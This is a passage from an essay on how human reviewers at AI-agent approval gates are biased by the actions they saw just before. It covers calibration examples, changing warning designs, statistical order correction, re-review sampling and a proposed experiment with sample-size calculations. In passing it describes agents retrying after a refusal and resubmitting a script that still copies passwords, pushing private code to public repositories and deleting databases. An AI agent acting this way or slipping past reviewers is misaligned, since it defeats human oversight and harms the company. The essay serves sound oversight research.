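The screen could also show the same few examples of mild and severe actions beside every item, so that the reviewer's scale doesn't depend on the previous item. In the earlier range-frequency calculation, the request for access to every repository scored 1.00 after routine work and 0.57 after an attempted database deletion. If every screen also showed a test run and a database deletion as fixed examples, the theory predicts scores of 0.61 and 0.53. The previous item would hardly matter, but the request would look fairly mild every time. A better example would be the mildest request that the company wants reviewers to refuse.

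No study found so far tests fixed examples at an approval gate. The students in Rodríguez and Blanco's experiment still showed a contrast effect when they could see the legal range of sentences. Those ranges varied from crime to crime, but the result suggests that showing official guidance doesn't always prevent the effect. Palo Alto University's *It's all relative*, a summary of research on juries, notes that judgments shift toward some reference points and away from others.

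Wang and Pananjady describe how people who grade admissions essays full-time occasionally receive a calibration essay and are told if their grade is off. Reviewers of agent actions could likewise judge borderline examples and get feedback.

Showing two actions side by side helps people decide which is worse, but an approver has to decide whether each one is acceptable. A leak can be unacceptable even if it is less harmful than the one shown next to it. Side-by-side display is more useful for comparing a refused action with the version the agent resubmits. With the resubmitted script described earlier, it would show that the script no longer deletes anything but still copies passwords.

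Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them. At an approval gate, the reviewer could rate an action's severity before seeing the filter's score. This would take time, and reviewers under pressure might click a rating without thinking. A factual question such as "Who will be able to read this code?" may work better, because the reviewer has to find the code's destination to answer it. Neither version has been tested in agent review, so it makes sense to try them only on actions that are hard to undo.

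### Warnings that change appearance

People who see many routine prompts can learn to ignore important ones. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) found that people who had got used to a frequent, harmless notification paid less attention to a security warning they had never seen before, and were less likely to obey it. The effect was stronger when the notification and the warning looked alike, and the researchers attribute it to that resemblance, not to fatigue.

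Changing a warning's appearance made a large difference in the same group's phone-app experiment. Students began by rejecting 87% of the apps that asked for a risky permission. By the end, that rate had fallen to 55% among those who always saw the same warning design and 76% among those who saw changing designs. The students knew which permissions to reject and had passed a quiz on them.

A company could therefore give pushes and deletions a different layout from test runs. It is safer to base the layout on what an action can affect, for example by using a distinct design for anything that leaves the company's network. If the layout depends on the filter's score instead, a push that the filter misjudges will look routine.

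### Can statistics remove the bias afterward?

If reviewers score actions for severity, a company could try to correct the scores for order. Wang and Pananjady's method assumes that people judge each item by its rank among the items so far. The score for the item in position t is

y = r / (t + 1) + noise

where r is the item's rank among the first t items, counting from the lowest. The first item always has a rank of 1, so apart from noise it scores 1/2, however severe it is. Later scores become more accurate because the reviewer has more to compare with.

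The table shows five actions under this model, without noise.

| Position | True severity rank | Score | Rank by score | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (mildest) | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |

The last action looks mild because it follows three severe ones, and it scores lower than the mildest action. To correct this, the algorithm multiplies each score by t + 1 and rounds to the nearest possible rank. For the last action, 0.33 × 6 is about 2, so the algorithm places it second among the five.

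Wang and Pananjady tested the model by asking people to rate circles by size on a ten-point scale. The same large circles scored an average of 8.99 after small circles and 6.78 after large ones. In another test, 50 people saw circles in the order shown in the table. Of these, 25 correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, but 16 of them had given ratings that didn't match what they remembered.

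The correction did not always help. When the researchers used every possible order of five circles, the uncorrected ratings were already good and the algorithm overcorrected them. The algorithm did better when it accounted for people's prior experience, but someone has to estimate how much they had. Wang and Pananjady recommend the method only as an additional aid, for instance to pick out cases that deserve another look.

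The model fits an approval gate poorly. It needs scores, while most gates record only "allow" or "refuse". It also assumes contrast, where a flagrant action makes the next one look milder. If a flagrant action instead makes reviewers harsher on the next one, the algorithm will push an inflated score even higher. A corrected ranking also doesn't determine the cutoff between allowing and refusing.

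Timing is a more basic problem. A competition can revise its ranking after the last performance, but once an agent has pushed code, strangers may copy it before anyone corrects the score. A later correction can still improve training and statistics. Because the algorithm can process items one at a time, an approval gate could in principle apply the correction before releasing an action, but that would mean trusting an untested model to overrule the reviewer.

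### Taking a second look

A company could instead have someone re-review a random sample of approved actions and every approved action that came right after a flagrantly bad one. AWS already advises companies to log who answered each request and when, which is enough to reconstruct what each reviewer had just seen.

The random sample estimates how many bad actions get through, which an approval rate can't do. It has to be fairly large. If one approval in 200 was a mistake, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 600 has a 95% chance. Few approvals will have followed a flagrant action, so all of those can be checked.

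The second look should come from another reviewer, or from the same one on another day. The reviewer should see the action after an ordinary harmless one, without knowing the original decision. Including some refused actions in the set would keep the reviewer from assuming that everything in it had been approved. The reviewer still needs the session's history. If the flagrant action came from the same agent, the history should include it, even though this makes the new context less different from the original one.

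When an action is hard to undo, a second reviewer should check it before it runs. After a push, the reviewer can still limit the damage by making the repository private and replacing any passwords in it.

If second reviewers overturn more of the approvals that followed a flagrant action, the reason may be contrast, or it may be that the approved actions were more dangerous, since agents often retry after a refusal. Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that randomizes which action reviewers see before the one they are judging.

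### The missing experiment

Each participant would review a series of harmless actions in random order, then meet one subtle bad action: a push of private code to a public repository, with the destination visible on the screen. The computer would randomly choose what came immediately before it:

- a harmless test run;
- a similar flagrant action, such as an attempt to post customer records on a public website;
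- a dissimilar flagrant action, such as an attempt to delete a production database.

The experiment could change only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did, so that nothing dangerous runs. The flagrant action should come from a different agent working on an unrelated project, so that bias isn't confused with reasonable suspicion. A second version using the same agent would show how much that suspicion adds.

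Further groups should see a harmless but slightly unusual push in place of the bad one. The researchers would record refusals and reading time for everyone. They would ask for severity ratings only after the decision, because asking earlier could change the decision.

| Effect of the flagrant action | Severity rating of the bad push | Reading time | Refusals of the bad push | Refusals of the harmless push |
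|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later actions look milder | Lower | Same | Fewer | Fewer |
| Reviewers become stricter | Same or higher | Same | More | More |
| Reviewers read more closely | Higher | Longer | More | Same or fewer |

These effects could occur together. For example, participants might read for longer but rate the push as less severe. Comparing the two flagrant actions would show whether any extra care is limited to actions that resemble the one that caused it.

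Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. Suppose contrast reduces this to 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.17 − 0.12)² ≈ 775

The three groups that see the bad push would therefore need about 2,325 people in total. Anthropic's 1,053 testers, split into three groups, would have been enough to detect only a larger fall, to about 10%. Detecting a rise from 17% to 22% takes about 980 people per group, because rates closer to 50% vary more by chance. Correcting for two comparisons with the harmless predecessor would raise the number needed to detect the original fall from 775 to about 940 people per group.

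Those numbers hold only if everyone notices the flagrant action. Many of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command, and an action can't make the next one look milder if the reviewer doesn't notice it. If only half of the participants noticed it, a five-point effect would shrink to 2.5 points, and each group would need about 3,330 people. The researchers therefore have to make the flagrant action hard to miss. If they instead analyzed only the participants who refused it, they would be comparing unusually careful people with everyone else.

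A smaller first version of the experiment could use people whose only task is to review. Yan's participants supervised an assistant through a simulated morning, afternoon and evening, and were told to treat it like a new assistant. Those who judged every action caught about 60% of the overreaches. The same proportional fall would lower that rate to about 42%, which a study with about 120 people per group could detect. The result would apply to attentive queue reviewers, so the larger experiment would still be needed for developers who approve actions while doing other work.
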